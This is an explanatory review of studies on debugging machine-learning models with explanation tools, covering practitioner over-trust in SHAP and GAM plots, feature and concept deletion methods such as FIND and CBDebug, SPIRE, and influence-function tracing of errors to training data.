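Each *f* can be drawn as a curve, so the plots show the model itself. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a reward fairly among players.

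For 10% of the people with high incomes, the team replaced the real age with 38, the average in the data. Engineers sometimes fill in missing values this way. The model learned that 38-year-olds were especially likely to earn a lot, and the age plot had a spike at 38.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
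| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994, possibly out of date | 10 |
| Too few errors to suggest improvements from | 8 |

The participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the team gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did best on two problems that the plots did little to reveal. One was that the data came from 1994 and might be out of date, which people can see without a plot. The other, the last in the table, was a limit of the explanations themselves. For the remaining four, the participants noticed a problem in only 11 of 44 cases.

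One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, got a result that matched SHAP's on age, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not have exposed the problem, because it used the same altered data as the model. The plots accurately showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but these participants failed to ask whether that pattern made sense in the real world.

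Kaur and colleagues describe this as over-trust. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The eleven participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. But two people mostly gave up on the tools because they found them unclear.

To test this on a larger scale, the team surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Overall, roughly two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the plots of individual predictions meant, and 1.9% could do so for the plots of the whole model.

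People with more machine learning experience tended to give lower deployment ratings. But one person with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' saw no signs of a problem in the rearranged plots.

### Why stop at a plausible answer?

The 2020 study had no group without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the tools made people's judgements worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a similar income dataset and model. Two of the groups had interactive tools, which let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

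| Tool | People | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 25 | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM plots | 24 | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42% | 4.6 |
| Interactive dashboard with a GAM | 22 | 41% | 3.3 |
| Interactive What-If Tool with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 |

Kaur and colleagues explain the result through bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention. People often "satisfice", accepting the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing every option. Someone given a finished chart has such an answer immediately, while someone who has to write code to get the chart must first think about what they want to know.

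This would help explain why capable people accepted the spike at 38. They could read the chart, they could easily imagine that people earn more in mid-career, and they did not have to investigate further. Experience with machine learning or with the tools did not make satisficing less likely in the 2024 experiment. People who were less confident in their answers, or more suspicious of the data, tended to be more accurate, but these correlations were weak.

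Participants found the interactive tools more tiring than the static plots, asked for more hints, and were no more accurate. The team had hoped the tools would encourage people to think more carefully.

The scores are weaker evidence for satisficing than they appear. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random clicking would score 40%. The groups with tools scored barely higher. Two of the wrong options were meant to tempt participants by matching either the most obvious part of a chart or a common assumption about income. These drew between 38% and 46% of the answers in the groups with tools, compared with 35% in the group without and 40% for random clicking. Some participants may have accepted a plausible story, but others may have hurried through the survey for the $25 gift card. The comments from 2020 are better evidence that a chart can lead people to accept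 a bug.

The comparison group also had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking features by importance and a link to a tool for explaining individual predictions. For one question, the optional hint contained the chart that the other groups saw automatically. People in this group used about three of the five hints, twice as many as people with static plots. So the experiment mainly compared explanations that appear automatically with explanations that people have to fetch or build. It does not show that engineers would do better with no explanations.

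### Why the bird study went better

The number of bugs found in the bird study can't be compared directly with the number of problems noticed in the income study, because the bugs were different. Still, the overall results were opposite, and the studies differed in several ways that could explain this.

Balayn and colleagues give much of the credit to their interactive interface. The 2024 experiment suggests that interactivity alone is not enough, although its tools were built for general use. The bird probe, by contrast, placed correct and incorrect predictions side by side, which may have helped more than interactivity did.

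The range of explanations probably helped too. A participant could get an idea from a concept list and check it against photographs, or the reverse. In the income studies, each person had only one tool, and its charts all showed the same feature scores in different forms. The bird experts' page also gave participants something to compare the model with, and all but one used it. The income studies had no equivalent, such as a note that incomes don't normally jump at 38.

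Time may partly explain why the bird study's results differed from those of the 2024 experiment, where people with tools spent around four minutes on the questions. Participants in the bird study had an hour, with a researcher listening and later pointing out four failures. When people got stuck, hearing how others had used the explanations was enough to help them find bugs. But the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study also worked in person with researchers and still missed most of the problems.

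The task is probably the most important difference. Participants in the bird study had to look for faults, and they could start with birds the model got wrong. The income model was about 90% accurate, and the people studying it were asked about matters such as the relationship between age and income, with no hint that anything was wrong. The bird study supports this explanation, because the same people with the same tools investigated visible errors but, until someone prompted them, overlooked bugs that caused none. The earlier dog-breed experiment also fits, since people with TCAV scores rejected a spurious model only after a warning.

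The bugs may also have differed in how easy they were to explain away. A cactus is clearly not part of a woodpecker, but one can easily think of a reason why people aged 38 might earn well.

### How engineers debug at work

Interviews suggest that engineers rarely use explanations as extensively as the participants in the bird study did. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners, all with at least three years in industry or public organisations, how they would check a model that recognised rooms in a house. These may be the same interviews that preceded the bird study, since both involved the same number of people and the same type of model.

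Most of the practitioners described a process of trial and error. The most experienced usually began by trying different network designs and training settings, and looked at the photographs last. Only three tested a suspected cause other than by making a correction and seeing whether the model improved. One of these three described a test that took less work. If a model seemed to associate white with kitchens, this practitioner would hide everything in the picture that wasn't white and see whether the model's confidence increased.

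Trial and error at least tests the repair, which the bird study did not do. But retraining takes time, and a better score does not prove that the engineer was right about the cause. Adding photographs of kitchens without white cupboards might help just because the model has more kitchens to learn from.

These practitioners used almost no explanations other than heat maps. They used heat maps to look for problems in the data, to judge whether the model had learned anything sensible, to check the model one last time before release, and to show clients what the model was relying on. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." But a model can score highly by using a spurious signal, as in the example of the wolves in snow.

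Practitioners make limited use of explanations partly because they are unfamiliar with them. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Many did not know about methods other than those they used, and when the researchers showed experienced participants an unfamiliar kind of explanation, only half could think of a use for it. Even self-described experts needed continuing help with such methods. The study also traced practitioners' difficulties to how teams framed problems and worked together, which a better algorithm would not necessarily change.

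More recent interviews suggest that explanation methods have had little effect on everyday debugging at news organisations. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. None of the organisations reported using explainability algorithms, although one participant thought engineers on the team might use feature attribution. Debugging was mostly manual and unsystematic. Engineers picked a few readers and checked their recommendations, or compared a reader's history with those of similar readers. One had tried asking a chatbot for help and said its mistakes wasted more time than it saved.

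Eight of the 15 named data, back-end systems or infrastructure among their main difficulties. A feature attribution will not help much when the problem is two incompatible databases. When recommendations were unsuitable, teams often relied on rules applied to the model's output, such as removing all political programmes from a list. Such a rule can protect readers immediately, but it leaves the bug in the model.

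## Repairing a classifier by deleting words or concepts it should not use

An engineer who learns from an explanation that a model relies on snow still has to find a way to remove that reliance. Some systems shorten this step by letting users edit the explanation. Users see the words or concepts behind the model's decisions and delete the ones it should not use, and the system changes the model to match. Researchers can then measure whether the model improved, as well as whether users noticed a problem.

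### Dragging words up and down

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) call this approach explanatory debugging in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. A classifier sorts new messages into the folders, and the user can see and change the words it uses to sort them.

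The classifier uses naive Bayes, a method simple enough to explain almost completely. It gives each folder a score for each message:

folder score = (folder's share of the training messages) × P(first word) × P(second word) × …

Each P is the probability of finding that word in the folder, and the message goes to the folder with the highest score. The classifier estimates the probabilities by counting:

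P(word) = (count of the word in the folder + *p*) ÷ (total of the same sum for every word)

Normally *p* is 1, so that a word that has never appeared in the folder doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. EluciDebug draws the probabilities as bars. When the user drags a bar up, *p* increases, and the classifier treats the word as if it had appeared in that folder more often. The bars show the numbers the classifier uses, so the explanation is faithful and a correction takes effect immediately.

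Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes teaching the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. They began with five labelled messages for each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people had the explanations and could edit the words, while the other 37 could only label messages. Those who could edit added an average of 34.5 words and removed 8.2, but labelled only 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group.

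Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a classifier puts messages in a folder where they do not belong or leaves out messages that do.

| Words available to the classifier | F1 with explanations and editing | F1 with labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The top row favours explanations, but the comparison group's classifiers in that row could use only ten words at a time. Kulesza and colleagues set this limit to keep the explanations readable, but the comparison group saw no explanations and so did not benefit from it. Without the limit, people who only labelled messages ended up with better classifiers. The 0.87 in the bottom row also weakens the case for explanatory debugging. It comes from ordinary classifiers, each trained on a few dozen of the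 editing group's labels without their changes to the words, and these did about as well as the classifiers people had edited by hand.

Explanations did make each label or edit more effective. After the same number of labels and edits, the comparison group never had better classifiers than the group that saw explanations, which could matter to someone with few messages to label. People who saw explanations also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. However, test scores correlated only weakly with the quality of people's classifiers.

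The classifier's main defect was that it had too few examples, and labelling adds more. Labelling would do much less to counter a spurious signal that runs through all the data.

### Switching off features of a neural network

The hockey and baseball messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old online discussions with many such signals. A classifier can often tell the groups apart by regular contributors' names or even their punctuation. In a 2021 survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe how Ribeiro and colleagues, who ran the husky experiment, repaired a classifier trained on this collection. Crowd workers looked at explanations of ten predictions and picked out words that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. It generalised better after each of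 three such rounds.

A neural network combines words into features, so there may be no single word to delete. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people delete the features instead. Its networks had 30 features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words. For each class, the last layer multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results.

For each feature, FIND collects the phrases from the training data that activate it and draws them as a word cloud, with the phrases that activate it most strongly drawn largest. Ten crowd workers say which class the cloud fits, or that it could be either. If the majority's answer differs from the class the feature supports in the network, FIND multiplies the feature by zero and retrains the last layer.

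Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first checked that people could judge features this way. They ranked the features of a restaurant-review classifier by the workers' answers and switched off ten at a time. Accuracy fell most without the ten highest-ranked features and rose slightly without the ten lowest, so the workers' answers did reflect which features helped the classifier.

FIND worked well on posts about Christianity and atheism from 20 Newsgroups. It switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which had picked up contributors' names. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. A small loss on the original posts is expected from a successful repair, since the names did help there.

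In another test, networks classified biographies as belonging to surgeons or nurses, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off about 11 features with FIND lowered two measures of the difference in error rates between men and women, one from 0.250 to 0.163 and the other from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure made a detector of abusive language more biased. Previous work had found that networks trained on the detector's dataset tended to classify text about women as abusive. FIND switched off 12 features based on the crowd workers' answers, and gender bias increased on both the original data and a second dataset. The workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. Perhaps the network relied more heavily on these features after the others were switched off.

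Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one person to switch off every feature that involved gendered words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced three of the four bias measures, but F1 fell by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on the other. The workers had correctly answered the question they were given, but a feature can be both relevant to the task and biased. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with deleting or changing features inside large language models, where one feature often affects several behaviours.

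### Easy bugs and weak comparisons

A 2021 survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni covers 15 studies that used explanations and human feedback to repair models that work with language. Thirteen of the studies involved classifying text, five used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, and only two tested pretrained language models such as BERT. Four simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. At the time, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen such methods widely used outside research.

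The survey reports a criticism that many of the bugs were too easy. An engineer could remove names and punctuation from 20 Newsgroups with a short script, without seeing an explanation. It is less clear how well the methods would handle a bug that affects only a few inputs. A summary of the whole model might not show it, and someone reading explanations one by one might have to read many before finding it. One surveyed study also found that people's feedback improved the model only slightly when it was already reasonably good.

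Most of the studies compared a model before and after the repair, or compared versions of the researchers' own method. FIND's two debugging experiments have this weakness. Retraining the last layer without switching off any features, or after switching off random ones, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the workers' choices.

The survey also suggests that people tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and that people without expertise are poor at adjusting numerical weights. This favours a simple choice between keeping and deleting features over the bars in EluciDebug. But deletion can only remove something the model has learned. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that it is harder to use feedback to teach a model something new, and a model that has relied on a spurious signal may need to learn something new.

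### Models that have to go through concepts

Deleting a word makes sense, but deleting a pixel usually doesn't. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe image classifiers with parts that people can name. The classifier works in two stages:

concepts = *g*(image), label = *f*(concepts)

For a knee X-ray, *g* estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones. Then *f* grades the arthritis using only those ten estimates. Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to output one number per concept. They train it on images that experts have annotated with both the concepts and the final label, and penalise errors in either.

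Restricting the model to named concepts lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. On knee X-rays, the best versions had an error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version used 112 concepts such as wing colour and got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Suppose the model reports a bone spur, but the radiologist sees that it is just a flaw in the image. She can set that concept to "absent", and *f* recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the annotated values, accuracy improved substantially. But each correction fixes only one patient's result, and the model will make the same mistake with the next flawed image.

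A concept's name may also be misleading. The model could learn to report "webbed feet" whenever an image contains water, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that skewed test data can hide such errors. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the concepts in these models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. That result depends on the reliability of the explanation methods applied to the trained models.

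### What is left after a deletion

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) try to repair the model itself. They use two kinds of concept model that do not require experts to annotate every image. In PIP-Net, a concept is a type of image patch the network has learned to recognise, and the user sees the ten training patches that activate it most. The other kind, from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), uses CLIP to score each image for named concepts such as "beach" or "hooked beak". In both, the last stage is a weighted sum, so the user can delete a concept by setting its weights to zero.

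To see why this may not be enough, suppose a model recognises water birds like this:

water bird score = 3 × beach + 2 × harbour + 1 × hooked beak

Deleting "beach" leaves "harbour", which also indicates water, so the model still relies on the background. Deleting both leaves only the beak. Its weight is small because the model could classify most of the training photographs by their backgrounds, so it may now recognise very few water birds. Enouen and Galhotra identify both problems, and retraining on the same photographs does not necessarily solve either. In one of their examples, the original model used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise water birds. After users removed the background concepts and the model was retrained, it used "water" instead. For land birds, it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

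Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It first records how strongly each training photograph activates the concepts that the user has rejected. Next, it makes a copy of these records in which it shuffles the bird labels, so that backgrounds no longer predict birds. It trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled records from the real ones. If *η* is the probability this classifier gives that a record is shuffled, the photograph gets the weight

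weight = *η* ÷ (1 − *η*)

A water bird in a forest is rare in the real data but more common in the shuffled data. If *η* is 0.875 for that photograph, its weight is 7, and it counts seven times as much in retraining as a photograph with a weight of 1. These are the average weights from one user's choices on Waterbirds, the set of composite pictures with land and water backgrounds:

| Training photographs | Number | Average weight |
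|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Only 5% of the water birds are on land, but these weights raise their share of the water-bird total to almost 40%. Land birds on land still make up 88% of the land-bird total, so the weights reduce the link between bird and background without removing it. CBDebug's last step weakens the link further by adding pieces of the rejected concepts to photographs with low weights. For example, it pastes bamboo into a picture of a water bird on water and keeps the label "water bird".

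Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs in which the animal is correlated with whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on its worst combination of animal and setting.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Named concepts, Waterbirds | Named concepts, MetaShift |
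|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Delete concepts | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Delete and retrain normally | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Delete and retrain with weights | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug (weights and added pieces) | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little and seriously harmed the models with named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts, while the other models use only 10 to 30 and so have fewer left after deletion. CBDebug improved all four results without lowering average accuracy. However, the improvements on MetaShift were modest, and the largest improvement varied widely between sessions (standard deviation of 16 percentage points).

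### Six students and a language model

Six computer science graduate students made the choices behind these results, each marking spurious concepts in all four settings. They had more help than an engineer would normally get, because their instructions explained spurious signals with the example of wolves and snow and told them that the list of named concepts included some "potentially spurious candidates". People given concept scores in the dog-breed study had also needed a warning.

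Even so, the students often disagreed. When two students inspected the same PIP-Net model, their average agreement was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for named concepts it was 51.4% and 44.8%. This may be partly because some of the names are ambiguous. For example, "tree-clinging-like body" describes a bird's shape, but a student might reasonably take it as a clue about the background.

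Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, judge each named concept from a short description of the task. With its choices, CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 25.8% to 58.3% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on MetaShift. The students' choices had produced similar results, so people were not needed to identify irrelevant concepts, such as a beach in a photograph of a bird. The language model's choices also helped with photographs of faces, where classifiers of hair colour had learned to rely on sex. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, which may be too large a loss.

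Neither a student nor a language model can reject a concept that is missing from the list. The researchers included backgrounds such as "beach" and "forest" in their lists because they knew what the models were likely to rely on. An engineer who doesn't know that some X-rays have a hospital tag might leave it off the list, as they might with TCAV. PIP-Net reduces this risk by finding its own concepts, although a slight blur might be hard to recognise in a set of patches.

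The list also needs good concepts for the model to use in place of the deleted ones. Enouen and Galhotra added hundreds of descriptions of birds because an earlier list had nothing that distinguished water birds well from land birds. If users had deleted all the backgrounds from the earlier list, the model would have had little left to base its classifications on. Lee and colleagues note that lists experts make for one task do not transfer easily to others.

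### Hiding the tennis player

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) replaces the user's search with a direct test. Its system, SPIRE, works on photographs in which someone has outlined every object. To test whether a model relies on people to detect tennis rackets, SPIRE takes photographs that contain both, covers up the person, and counts how often the model changes its answer about the racket. One model changed its answer 63% of the time. It found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in photographs without them. In one photograph, a heat map seemed to show that the model was not using the person, yet the model missed the racket when the person was removed.

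SPIRE ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found 29 pairs in which the answer changed at least 40% of the time. In some of these, the presence of one object made the model less likely to report the other. For example, it was less likely to report a tie if there was a cat in the picture. A person can then decide which patterns are spurious, which is easier than interpreting dozens of heat maps because the result for each pair is one number with a plain meaning.

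To repair the model, SPIRE adds edited photographs to the training set until the second object no longer predicts the first. For example, a training set might have 90 photographs with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. SPIRE would add or remove objects in copies of these photographs to bring every group up to 90. It tries to make equal numbers of edited photographs with and without rackets, so that the model does not learn that a grey patch means "racket".

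Plumb and colleagues tested the repaired models on the original mix of photographs and on a balanced mix, in which the spurious object was equally common in photographs with and without the main object. The scores are average precision, which is 100 if the model ranks every photograph with the object or class above all the others.

| Task | Original mix, before and after | Balanced mix, before and after |
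|---|---|---|
| Objects in COCO | 64.1 → 63.7 | 46.2 → 47.3 |
| Runways and streets | 95.0 → 92.8 | 48.9 → 83.2 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 78.3 → 78.8 | 71.0 → 76.4 |

The model that recognised runways had relied on aeroplanes, and SPIRE repaired most of the damage this caused. The average improvement across the 29 COCO patterns was much smaller, but the strongest earlier method lowered the balanced score, to 44.7. SPIRE also raised the score from 38.9 to 41.3 on a separate collection of images of objects in unusual places, without further training. In the skin-lesion test, the spurious signal was a coloured sticker. There were too few real photographs of malignant lesions with stickers, so the balanced score depends partly on edited ones.

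SPIRE can test only objects that somebody has outlined or that software can locate, so it would not have found that a photograph's brightness made a goldfinch look red. Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that needs only a yes-or-no label for whether a person is present. Like TCAV, it finds a direction for "person" in the model's activations. It then uses that direction to add or remove the person in the activations instead of in the photograph. On the racket task, this raised the balanced score from 79.9 to 81.0, about the same as editing the photographs.

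### Balancing the data without an explanation

Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, two methods that need neither explanations nor labels for the background. Both give extra weight to training examples that are hard for a model to classify, assuming that the spurious signal points to the wrong answer in those examples. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, Learning from Failure reached 75.4% on the worst group, compared with 79.4% for CBDebug and 71.9% for the original model. On MetaShift, it reached 56.0% against CBDebug's 57.3%, a difference well within the variation between sessions. CBDebug's advantage over Learning from Failure, which uses no human input, was therefore fairly small, though Just Train Twice did not help at all.

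A stronger baseline would label the background of every training photograph and balance the groups directly. CBDebug does something similar, using concept scores instead of labels. On Waterbirds with named concepts, its weights alone did as well as the full method, which suggests that balancing produced most of that improvement. True labels should be more accurate than concept scores, and one person could probably label the 4,795 training photographs in a day, but Enouen and Galhotra did not test this baseline. Plumb and colleagues did not compare SPIRE with reweighting either, because earlier studies had found reweighting less effective than editing images or changing the training objective.

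An engineer can balance the backgrounds only after deciding that backgrounds matter. On a benchmark like Waterbirds, everyone knows this in advance, so it is a poor test of whether explanations help. In a new dataset, the engineer might look for objects that often appear together, but SPIRE's results show that this can mislead. When Plumb and colleagues created strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the models showed little sign of relying on the correlation in five of the pairs. Models can also rely on an object that isn't correlated with the one they are detecting. People appeared in 54% of all the COCO photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the two were uncorrelated, yet the model still relied on people to detect toothbrushes.

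## Tracing errors to training examples

SPIRE and CBDebug change the training data, but only after someone has named an object or concept that the model should not use. With influence functions, an engineer instead picks an error, and the method ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it. If the top examples are wrong, the engineer knows which ones to correct.

### What if one example had been missing?

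Koh and Liang ask how the loss on a test case would change if one example had been missing from the training set. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training set. To get an exact answer, an engineer would drop the example, retrain and compare, but ranking a million examples this way would mean training a million models. Influence functions estimate the answer from one trained model:

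change in test loss if the example is dropped ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(test) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(example)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇*L*(example) has one number per weight, showing how the example's loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and so which way training on the example moves the weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, removing one example hardly moves the weights, because even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts it into an estimated movement of the weights, and the test gradient, ∇*L*(test), converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

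Suppose a model with a single weight, *w*, predicts the price of an order as *w* × the number of tickets. Its training data contain two orders of one ticket for €2, one order of two tickets for €4, and one order of two tickets for which somebody typed €9. The loss is half the squared error. Because of the typo, training gives *w* = 3 instead of 2, so the model predicts €3 for a test order of one ticket that really costs €2. The loss on that order is 0.5.

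The gradient for an order is the number of tickets × (predicted price − recorded price). This gives 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 for the test order and 2 × (6 − 9) = −6 for the typo. *H* is the average of the squared ticket counts, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The estimated effect of dropping the typo is therefore ¼ × 1 × (1/2.5) × (−6) = −0.6.

| Order dropped | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
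|---|---|---|
| One ticket, €2 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Two tickets, €4 | +0.40 | +0.89 |
| Two tickets, €9 (typo) | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The estimates rank the orders correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. The estimate for the typo is impossible, because a loss of 0.5 cannot fall by 0.6. The formula assumes that dropping one example barely changes the weights, which is untrue with four examples but more reasonable with thousands. Koh and Liang checked their estimates for a network that classifies handwritten digits by dropping each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and retraining. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, although the network had only 2,616 weights.

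### Four children and 4,147 emails

Koh and Liang also deliberately skewed the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, which were used to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only three of the 24 children under ten had returned. The team deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the team picked a misclassified child and calculated each training patient's influence on that prediction, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

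All four records were correct, so deleting the influential ones would have been a poor repair. The training data needed more records of children. The ranking showed where the problem was, but an engineer would still have had to work out how to fix it.

Wrong labels have a more obvious repair. They hardly changed the heat maps in the bird and dog experiment, but influence functions can help to find them. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails. They then estimated each email's influence on itself, meaning how much the loss on that email would rise if the filter were trained without it. Mislabelled emails tend to score highly because a filter trained on the other emails is likely to predict the opposite label.

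The team simulated a person who checked the emails in order of this score and corrected every flipped label. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, checking in this order found wrong labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. The paper shows the results only as curves. For scale, someone who checks 415 emails should find about 41 of the wrong labels if the order is random, and all of them if the ranking is perfect.

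An engineer can act on such a ranking by relabelling, removing or adding examples and retraining, but judging the examples is difficult. The simulated person never made a mistake, but in the dog-breed study, people who saw influential examples gave the normal and spurious models the same median rating. The spam filter was also a simple model based on word counts, and the formula suits such a model much better than it suits a deep network.

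### Retraining robots on better demonstrations

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained robots to imitate human demonstrations, watched each robot attempt its task, and scored every success +1 and every failure −1. For each action in an attempt, they estimated how much each demonstration had made that action more likely. Multiplying a demonstration's estimates by the scores of the corresponding attempts and adding up the results gives its influence on the success rate. They then ranked the demonstrations by influence, removed the lowest-ranked ones and retrained the robot.

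In one task, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, and it should have pulled vertically if another book was lying on top. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background, so the robot learned to use the background as a cue. It often pulled horizontally in front of a white background and made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of 25 attempts. The team then filtered the demonstrations by influence, which didn't require anyone to specify the background as the problem, and retrained the robot. After that, it succeeded in 84% of attempts.

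In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a larger object. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up first. The team changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original robot failed every time. Robots trained on demonstrations filtered or selected by influence succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. That was about as often as a robot trained on demonstrations that the researchers had picked with full knowledge of the problem.

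Ways of choosing data that need less computation did less well. Agia and colleagues ranked demonstrations by how closely they resembled successful attempts, but this was fairly ineffective in simulated tasks where successes and failures looked alike. A method that prefers predictable demonstrations barely helped with the books, because it favoured horizontal pulls, which were more uniform than vertical ones. In simulation, it chose the demonstrations that people had rated highest, but robots trained on them did no better than robots trained on CUPID's choices, and sometimes did worse.

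Filtering does not always help. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse. The engineer also has to decide how many to remove, and calculating the influences takes about as much computation as training the robot. The method scores each demonstration separately, so it does not account for their combined effects.

### Why language models are harder

Overlap between examples is a bigger problem for language models, because their training data may repeat the same fact in many documents. Dropping one of them changes little, since the model can learn the fact from the others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a model invented functions, so they knew which documents it had learned each function from. TRAK, which compresses gradients to make the calculation practical, found about 90%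 of the right documents when there was one per function, but less than 10% when there were 50.

BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question, did well throughout. The invented functions had distinctive names, which made word matching easy. When the team added documents that copied the format of the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents.

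Part of the problem is the loss function. If a model gives probability *p* to the correct next word, the usual loss is −log *p*, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is only 0.01 for a word the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence. The word that states the fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation, and averaging over the whole document reduces its influence further. Yu and colleagues used a different loss, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

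They also tested the new loss on real facts by deleting the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. A larger drop in its accuracy on those facts means the method found more of the documents responsible. Deleting the largest set of documents chosen by TRAK lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and 40% with the new one.

Even so, influence methods have no consistent advantage over text matching. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no attribution method was best at every task and that simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 did better than gradient-based methods on some earlier benchmarks but worse on Jiao and colleagues' test, which used paraphrasing to reduce shared wording. An engineer tracing a wrong fact should probably search for its words first, then use influence methods if the source may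 have worded it differently.

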